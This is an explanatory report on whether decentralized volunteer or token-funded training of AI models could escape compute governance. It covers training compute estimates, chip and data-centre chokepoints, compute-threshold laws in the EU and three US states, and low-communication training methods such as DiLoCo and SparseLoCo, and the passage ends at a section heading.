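# Could decentralized volunteer computing train frontier AI models beyond the reach of compute governance?

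## What the question is and the terms it needs

Decentralized training means training an AI model over the ordinary internet on machines that belong to many independent parties. Compute governance means overseeing AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres that developers use to build and run it. It works through chokepoints, which are stages with so few participants that acting on them affects everyone who depends on them. Very large data centres are one chokepoint, because they are hard to hide and few organisations can afford them. If thousands of scattered machines could train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date), a regulator who watched only the data centres would miss it.

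Writers with different aims agree that decentralized training of frontier models would matter for compute governance. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade if decentralized training keeps growing. Some builders hope for something close to that. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes compute as the bottleneck that gives governments control, and says a decentralized protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly".

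The question has two parts, whether open networks can train models at frontier scale and whether that training would escape compute governance. The first depends on engineering (whether slow connections can carry the data that training needs) and supply (whether enough owners would contribute enough chips). Epoch AI thinks the engineering is feasible but the supply is unlikely to appear this decade. The largest decentralized runs it counted at the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Networks that fall short of the frontier would still matter for governance, because a rule that works only through large data centres cannot reach models small enough to train without one.

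The other half of the question is whether such a network would stay dispersed. Even if anyone can join, most of the machines may end up in a few warehouses, or one company may end up setting the rules. In either case, a government again has somebody to regulate. There is already a dispute about this over Bittensor, a network on which the company Covenant AI trained a large model before leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* quotes Covenant AI's founder as saying of the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor, "That promise is a lie." This is an accusation by one party to a quarrel, but it concerns the property a network would need to escape oversight.

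### What training is

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which determine how it turns a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts from random parameters. The computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and measures how far off the predictions were. This measure is the loss. It then calculates, for every parameter, how much a small change would raise or lower the loss. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient, and it is as long as the list of parameters. A gradient update moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

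θ_new = θ_old − η · g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the step size, which engineers call the learning rate. Practical methods also use earlier gradients to choose the step, but the principle is the same. A large run repeats this cycle many times. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates.

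No single chip can do this for a large model. The parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. One chip would also take far too long. Developers therefore divide the work, and the simplest way is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. Each copy then arrives at a different gradient, because it has processed different text. If each applied its own, the copies would drift apart and the developer would end up with many badly trained models. So the chips first average their gradients,

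g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

for K copies, and every copy then makes the same update before the next batch begins. Where one copy is too big for a chip, developers also split the model itself, by layers or within layers, and this adds more traffic because one chip needs another's output before it can continue.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of what frontier training takes. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s and split the work in four ways at once. No step could finish until every chip had finished, so a single fault could stall the whole run. Even in a data centre with one owner and identical machines, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

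Connections inside a data centre are also much faster than those over the public internet. Avraham and colleagues put the links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and those between servers at tens of gigabytes per second. They expect hundreds of megabits per second between participants on the public internet, which is tens of megabytes, or about a thousand times less than between two servers. Epoch AI calculated that if DeepSeek v3 were trained in the ordinary way over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update would take about eight days to exchange and the run would last some 5,000 years. Nobody proposes to do this, and every large decentralized run so far has relied on methods that cut the traffic. The engineering question is mostly how far those methods can be taken.

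### How much computing a run takes

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.) A simple estimate gives the total for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradient afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4.

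Take a model with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, the dimensions that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report for the model that Covenant AI trained on Bittensor:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision usual in training, so a single one would need fifteen years to complete Covenant AI's training run, even at constant top speed. Covenant AI used more and newer chips, perhaps 160 at a time by Clark's count in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research. Clark compares that with the tens to hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a modern frontier model.

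The formula's estimates match two published figures. Epoch AI gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and a total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model's training compute can have legal consequences, since the EU presumes that a model above 10²³ FLOP is a general-purpose one (Sayssa, 2025, *Training compute*).

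One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they reached. In another of the Commission's examples reported by PPC Land, 370,000 hours of H100 time give a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed. For an open network, the estimate from parameters and tokens is usually easier, because the organisers tend to publish both figures and may not know exactly which chips took part.

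The formula counts only the arithmetic needed to train the model, so it leaves out work that a network throws away and hours that machines spend waiting. For models that send each token through only some of their parameters, N should include only the parameters in use. Two runs with the same total can also produce models of different quality, which matters for decentralized training because its methods for reducing traffic lower quality somewhat.

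### Who owns the machines and who may join

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) ask policymakers to distinguish between "distributed" and "decentralized" training, terms that people often use interchangeably. They define distributed training as training at several distant sites, coordinated by one central organization. Decentralized training uses machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinator.

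Large companies already practise distributed training. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data centre, and expect the practice to spread because finding enough electricity in one place is difficult. The largest runs, they wrote in 2025, drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and projections for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more. Spreading a run across sites does little to weaken oversight by a regulator who knows what to look for, because one company still runs all the sites and each is still a large industrial building.

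Writers do not use these terms consistently, so readers have to check which arrangement is meant. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about a single 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which is distributed training in the sense above. Clark calls the Covenant-72B run "distributed", although its machines had many owners.

Training runs with many owners differ in how machines join. Lidin and colleagues distinguish runs that accept only approved participants from permissionless runs, which are open to anyone who meets the technical rules. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, accepted only approved participants. At its largest, the INTELLECT-1 run used 112 H100 chips in 14 groups. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were permissionless.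 Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed to Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues describe. How machines join probably matters more for oversight than the number of owners, because a government can demand an organiser's list of approved participants or tell the organiser whom to refuse, while a permissionless run may have no such list.

The word "permissionless" describes the rule for entry, not the size of the machines. Most of the Pluralis contributors used consumer graphics cards, while Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. A run with open entry can still have someone in charge. Every machine that joined the Pluralis run had to pass through a single program, the Authorizer, which checked the machine's software, assigned it a part of the model and limited how fast newcomers could enter.

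Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote. Some networks synchronize the model through one server, and in others an organization assigns tasks and monitors the machines. Their definition, read strictly, would exclude even INTELLECT-1, which they use as their example, because someone had to approve its participants. It seems more useful to treat central control as a matter of degree and call training decentralized when the machines belong to many independent owners.

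In volunteer computing, as the term is normally used, people lend their machines without pay. The best-known case is Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins and had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Volunteers have also trained models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that used consumer hardware to finish a run in 22 days that would have taken a standard eight-chip server over three months. A token network, by contrast, pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, and Covenant-72B relied on such rewards.

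Payment changes who contributes to an open network. A volunteer usually lends a machine bought for some other purpose, but someone who expects payment can buy or rent machines specifically for the network, and will keep adding them as long as the reward exceeds the cost. Payment may therefore be what lets an open network grow large. It also gives contributors a reason to cheat, and a reason to seek the lowest prices for electricity and chips, which favours people who operate at scale. That makes it harder to predict whether a paid network would stay dispersed.

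### Why cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison

Bitcoin has paid strangers for computing work since January 2009, through a system called proof of work. Computers called miners collect recent transactions into a block, add an arbitrary number, and put the result through a function that turns any input into an unpredictable output. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid. There is no known shortcut, so miners guess trillions of times, while anyone else can check a winning guess with a single calculation. The miner who finds one adds the block to the shared record and collects the block reward, made up of newly created coins (3.125 bitcoin per block since April 2024) and the transaction fees. On average, a miner wins in proportion to its share of the hashrate, the total number of guesses per second. The software resets the target about every two weeks so that a block appears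 roughly every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Anyone with hardware, electricity and an internet connection can start mining without applying.

Mining thus resembles a token-funded training network in how it attracts hardware and how widely that hardware can be dispersed. Strangers supplied machines in return for tokens, without a company hiring them or an authority admitting them, and no AI network has approached the resulting scale. Epoch AI values the equipment and sites behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion. The record covers more than fifteen years of booms, crashes and government bans, and shows who still owned the machines after each. The industry began on home computers and later became concentrated. This history cannot settle whether the training itself would work, because a mining guess requires no communication between machines, while training requires them to exchange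 results throughout the run.

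## What compute oversight relies on

Compute governance works only while certain conditions in the AI industry hold. For example, only a few companies can make the chips, and each powerful model has a developer whom a regulator can identify. Decentralized training could change some of these conditions but not others.

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues set out the case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, and a government would rarely notice, but chips are physical goods that someone has to manufacture, ship and install. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute detectable (large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity), excludable (a supplier can refuse to sell) and quantifiable (an inspector can count chips and estimate their speed). They add that very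 few firms control the bottlenecks in chip production. A government could therefore use compute to find out who is developing advanced AI, direct resources towards work it favours, and enforce rules by cutting off supply. They also warn of threats to privacy and a concentration of power, among other dangers, and advise governments to exempt small-scale computing. Many of the machines in an open network might fall under that exemption.

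### Chips and export controls

At several stages of making an AI chip, companies have almost no choice of supplier. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, though Google, AMD and others also design their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory placed beside the processor. This memory is often nearly half the cost of a top chip, according to Kryś and colleagues. They suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and on the links between chips in a server. These stages are chokepoints for any government with authority over the suppliers, as long as no strong rival supplier appears.

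The United States began to use this position against China in October 2022, when the Department of Commerce required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington has changed the rules on which chips Chinese buyers can obtain almost every year since, both tightening and loosening them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case.

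An export licence controls where a chip goes but generally not what its owner trains on it, so someone in a permitted country can usually connect a chip to an open network without asking permission. Export licensing also requires officials to know where chips end up, which is difficult when traders resell them across borders.

### Large sites and cloud customers

Whoever buys a large number of chips still has to house and power them. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000. At half their top speed, these chips would perform

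70,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several American laws. A site of that size needs a grid connection and building permits, and satellites can photograph its halls and cooling equipment. An eight-chip server draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and would show up in none of these ways.

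In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz give further reasons why a company would hide little by spreading a run over several sites. They point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one that combines several sites, so a government could follow those companies' chip purchases. Anyone building in secret would also have to find scarce sites and chips, then lay fibre-optic cable between the sites, and that construction is easy to notice. This argument depends more on the small number of owners than on the size of the buildings, so it would not apply to a network of thousands of independent owners. Heim and Pilz also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, needs fewer exchanges between chips and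 could make both the large sites and the cables less necessary.

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. Governments have considered making those companies verify the identity of customers who rent enough for a large run, much as banks must verify who opens an account. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, describes two such plans. One was in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and the other was in a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Both were meant to spare small customers, but Ball objects that an evader can use any cut-off to work out how far to divide a run among facilities so that each part looks modest.

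Heim and Pilz reply that cloud companies already record their customers' usage and traffic, and could share these records to find the parts of a training run split among them. Kryś and colleagues also think detection would require sharing between providers, but judged in 2025 that work on customer checks was moving too slowly. Even a perfect scheme would cover only machines rented from cloud companies that obey the rule.

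### Registries and location checks

Several proposals would let officials track chips after they are sold. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips. Owners or sellers would report each transfer, so a regulator could see who had accumulated a large number. A registry that began with new sales would miss chips already in private hands unless their owners also had to register them.

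A location check would test whether a chip is where its owner claims. In the usual design, the chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Because a signal has a maximum speed, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Data in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's signal after 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, since that time covers the trip in both directions. This would show that a chip sold to a German company had not gone to China, but it would not identify the building, the user or the model in training.

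The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location checks for chips under export control, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them. Both proposals were aimed at smuggling, and a check designed to detect smuggling would not flag a chip that stays in a permitted country and joins an open network.

### Laws that set duties by training compute

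The first American rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state legislatures have since used the same threshold.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, and must notify the Commission within two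 weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

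The three American state laws share most of their definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit.

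| Law | Training compute | Does revenue count? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million | Signed; disclosure filings start in 2027, risk plans and audits in 2028 |

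Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, used about a twentieth of the EU amount and a two-hundredth of the American one.

The New York State Senate's earlier version of the RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this test with the revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The change would favour an open network, which could use $100 million worth of computing and have almost no revenue.

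### Who would answer for a model without a single developer

Regulators are used to dealing with companies that have names and offices. In November 2026, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If an open network trained a model, the Commission might not know whom to contact.

The EU's duties fall on the "provider", meaning a person or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. Under the Commission's guidelines, when many people or organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Covenant AI would therefore be easy to identify as the provider of Covenant-72B, and most current runs have a similar organiser. The provider would be harder to identify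 in a run without any coordinator. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is unclear whether volunteers who publish a model for free are engaged in one, or whether paying contributors in tokens would change the answer. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". That phrase might cover the participants in a decentralized run, although someone who only lent a graphics card could argue otherwise. California's SB 53 leaves "person" undefined. All three states' laws also use the word "initiated" or "initiates", which points to whoever launched the run, even if others supplied the machines. New York's law applies to models developed "in whole or in part" in the state, so one participant there might be enough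 for the law to cover a worldwide run.

Even if a court accepted all this, the consequences for an open network could be slight. Independent owners are not affiliates of one another, so their revenues would not be added together, and few networks would reach $500 million in revenue alone. The network would then be a frontier developer but not a large one. In New York and Illinois, the penalties for failing to publish required documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers. Both laws also penalise "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but neither defines "large frontier model". The EU has a stronger deterrent, because its fines can reach €15 million even for a provider with little turnover.

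An open network could also take a model that someone else has published and train it further. The Commission treats whoever does this as a new provider if the additional training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or seven times the total for Covenant-72B. The state laws count the original training run together with any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so it is unclear whether someone who makes a small change to another company's model must also count the compute used to train the original. A draft amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have counted an unaffiliated modifier as a frontier developer if the modified version met the definition, but the legislature left this provision out of the final text.

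These laws mostly do not bind distributors. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the Commission regards the developer, not the repository's owner, as the provider. The state laws likewise bind those who train models, not those who only host them. An exception applies in the EU when a developer has clearly excluded the European market. A company that builds the model into a product and sells it there then becomes the provider. In that case, regulators could pursue the company when the original developers are out of reach.

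In the EU, providers of free and open-source models need not prepare certain technical documents or, if based abroad, appoint a European representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk or the provider charges for access, so a token network that offered its model only through a paid service would not qualify. The three state laws do not exempt open-source models, and they define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify.

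### Whether thresholds are a sound basis for regulation

Ball thinks compute thresholds were a plausible first draft, adequate for getting the four or five largest developers to talk to the government but too weak a basis for rules that impose costs. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If legislators raise it to spare them, it may miss capable models, because developers learn to do more with less compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, some models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks. Ball's other example is OpenAI's o1, which performs better when it has longer to reason about a question, so part of its ability comes from computing done after training. Ball expected that early versions of o1 would have fallen outside SB 1047, a bill written to regulate the next generation of frontier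 models.

Ball also argues that decentralized training could make thresholds unworkable, but this applies to some thresholds more than others. A developer can avoid a rule based on how much computing each customer rents at each site by dividing a run among facilities. The EU and the three states count the total computing used for the finished model, which stays the same when a run is divided. However, it is difficult for them to find out that total because they depend on the developer to report it. Ball was writing mainly about training across several data centres, and considered a network of home computers unlikely.

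Defenders of thresholds can accept much of this and still want thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a regulator can then look closely at the few models above the threshold. The EU's law works roughly this way. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. A provider may argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most advanced, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold as one of them if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

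This is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures capability badly, provided that the regulator keeps the threshold up to date and also examines models below it. The EU's record on updating its threshold is mixed. The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technology requires it, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. However, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to revise the state's definitions, and consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them. Outside verification matters most for open networks,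 because a filter that relies on developers to report themselves does little when no one accepts the role of developer.

The controls in this section rest on four main assumptions:

| Assumption | Controls that need it | Where it is already weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are traceable | Export controls, registries, location checks | Resale across borders; chips sold before any registry exists |
| Large sites are visible | Monitoring of power, permits and imagery | Runs spread over many small sites |
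| A developer is identifiable | Reporting duties, audits, fines, customer checks | Runs without a coordinator; models that strangers modify |
| Compute tracks capability | Thresholds in the EU and the three states | More efficient training; computing done after training |

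## How training works over ordinary internet connections

A regulator can rely on watching large sites only while developers need them, and they need them mostly because chips exchange so much data during training. The estimate that training DeepSeek v3 over home connections would take 5,000 years gives an idea of the volume. Epoch AI assumed that at every update each participant sends a 32-bit number for each of the model's 671 billion parameters and receives as many back. At 60 megabits per second, this takes

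2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days, which over 235,000 updates adds up to the 5,000 years. In ten minutes, the same connection could synchronise a model of only about 600 million parameters. To do better, participants can exchange data less often, send fewer numbers, or use fewer bits for each number. These savings multiply, and the largest runs combine them.

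### Merging less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the basic method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Each participant, or peer, may be a single graphics card or a server with many. In the simplest case, every peer trains its own replica, a full copy of the model, and the peers merge their replicas from time to time. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure:

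1. All peers start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each peer trains its replica on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each peer subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m. The result is its pseudo-gradient, the total change since the last merge (with the sign reversed, so that it points the same way as a gradient).
4. The peers exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them, Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M for M replicas.
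5. They apply an "outer" update to θ_old, treating Δ as if it were a gradient. Every replica continues from the result, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose that one parameter starts at 0.50 and two replicas move it to 0.44 and 0.48. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, and the average is 0.04. The simplest outer update subtracts that average and arrives at 0.46, halfway between the two replicas. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so a parameter that has moved in the same direction over several merges moves further:

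v_new = β · v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α · (Δ + β · v_new)

Here v is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, β sets how slowly they fade (0.9 in the tests by Charles and colleagues), and α is the outer learning rate. Momentum lowers the loss considerably. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), a 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training.

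A pseudo-gradient adds up many steps taken from different points, so it is not a true gradient. Charles and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not fully justify using it as one, so the case for DiLoCo depends on experiments. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors could merge as rarely as every 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. Training DeepSeek v3 this way over home connections would still require 470 merges of eight days each, or about ten years.

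In simulations by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model needs connections of about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. Merging every 300 steps reduces this to 1.7 gigabits per second, which is still nearly thirty times the upload speed of a typical home.

DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory than ordinary training, because each peer stores the old parameters and the momentum as well as its current replica. A machine without enough memory can take part only if the network splits the model between machines, as in Avraham and colleagues' Pluralis-8B.

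### Merging in parts while training continues

In DiLoCo, the peers send nothing most of the time, then all exchange the whole model at once while their chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and merged them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, the peers merge one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each parameter still goes 100 steps between merges, but the peers never exchange the whole model at once. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the largest exchange was an eighth the size of a whole-model exchange.

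The peers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each peer blends it with its own copy, which has changed in the meantime. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues still advise keeping delays to five steps or fewer, since longer ones save little more time.

The last change was quantization, which means writing each number with fewer bits. Each peer sent its pseudo-gradients at 4 bits per value, one for the sign and three for the rough size, with no measured loss of quality. Peers still did their own calculations at full precision.

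Douillard and colleagues then combined all three changes to train a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Their method exchanged 11 terabytes between the sites, where ordinary training would have exchanged about 4,400, and both methods reached a loss of 2.45. However, their main experiments used only two replicas, the easiest case for any method of this kind.

The parts of Streaming DiLoCo also seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained during exchanges but merged all at once, without fragments. Training broke down with both groups of settings, after about 900 steps with one and about 500 with the other. Even a stable version would have saved little time on slow connections, because five steps of computing fill only a small part of a long exchange. Fragments also help with this by shortening each exchange.

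### Sending only the largest changes

Quantization alone can't shrink a number below one bit. Sparsification saves more by leaving out most of the numbers. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed and Covenant AI used for Covenant-72B, divides the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and sends only the largest changes from each chunk.

The peer does not discard the rest. It stores the unsent changes and adds them to those of the next round, a technique called error feedback. A parameter that keeps moving slightly in one direction will therefore build up a change large enough to send. At each merge, peer r calculates

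a_r = β · e_r + Δ_r

s_r = Q(Top-k(a_r))

e_r,new = a_r − s_r

and all R peers then make the same update:

θ_new = θ_old − α · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

In these formulas, e_r is the store of unsent changes, and β (usually 0.95) gradually shrinks old entries. Top-k keeps the k largest values in each chunk and sets the others to zero, and Q quantizes the values that remain. The peer sends the message s_r.

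These formulas have no outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues simply added Top-k to DiLoCo, quality fell sharply as they sent fewer values. They suspect that momentum kept repeating the few large changes that got through. The store of unsent changes also accumulates past pseudo-gradients, so they used it in place of momentum. With eight replicas, 15 steps between merges and about 3% of the values sent, their 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.70, which is better than DiLoCo's 2.76 and almost equal to ordinary training. Over the whole run, one peer sent about 2.8 gigabytes, compared with roughly 2,500 gigabytes for ordinary training.

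The choice of values matters, since sending the same number of values picked at random gave a loss of 2.98. Sending each value at 2 bits of precision worked as well as 32, but at 1 bit the loss rose to 4.79 and the model was useless.

Lidin and colleagues used stronger compression for Covenant-72B. From each chunk of 4,096 values, a peer sent 64, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position in the chunk (12 bits can label 2¹² = 4,096 positions). Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the compression is

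(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Most of the message consists of positions. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the compression ratio to nearly 220, but Lidin and colleagues found that this encoding took too much extra work. The achieved ratio falls to 73 when the baseline is 16-bit gradients instead of 32-bit ones. Since the peers merged only every 30 steps, each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a 32-bit gradient at every step.

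Compression reduces downloads less than uploads. Each peer selects different positions in the pseudo-gradient to send, so in Covenant AI's design every peer downloads the messages of all the others and averages them itself. For a 72-billion-parameter model, one message is about 2 gigabytes. With 20 peers, each downloads about 37 gigabytes per merge, and with about 150, each would download as much data as one uncompressed copy of the pseudo-gradient. A server could add the messages together first, but the network would then depend on that server.

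### What the methods achieved in practice

INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, used two of these savings. Its peers merged every 100 steps and sent their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per value. The peers, at most 14 of them, computed for about 38 minutes between merges. The exchange then took 8.3 minutes according to Lidin and colleagues and 7 according to Epoch AI. By the higher figure, the chips were computing for

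38 / (38 + 8.3) ≈ 82%

of the time. Streaming could probably have recovered most of the rest. One training step took about 23 seconds, so if the peers had divided the model into eight fragments, exchanging each would have taken about three steps, within the delay that Douillard and colleagues consider safe.

Lidin and colleagues report that each training round for Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so 94.5% of the time was spent computing. The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds they give, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte message takes 143 seconds, and downloading 19 of them takes ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. The peers would then have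 had much faster connections than an ordinary household, which would not be surprising for owners of data-centre servers.

Epoch AI estimated how far bandwidth alone would let a run like INTELLECT-1 grow. Going from 8 to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values would cut each message eightfold, which leaves room for a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so the compute grows with the square of its size, in this case 64-fold. Streaming might allow another doubling in size, and so four times more compute:

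(6 × 10²² FLOP) × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below the largest runs of 2025. It assumes that the techniques work together at a scale where nobody has tested them, and that someone supplies the chips.

The evidence on INTELLECT-1's quality is mixed. Epoch AI places it level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute, so decentralization seems to have reduced quality only modestly. But in tests by Lidin and colleagues, Meta's older Llama 2 7B beat it on all seven benchmarks, scoring 42% to INTELLECT-1's 33% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 2 7B used about 40% more compute, and the two models were trained on different data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

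### How quality falls as replicas multiply

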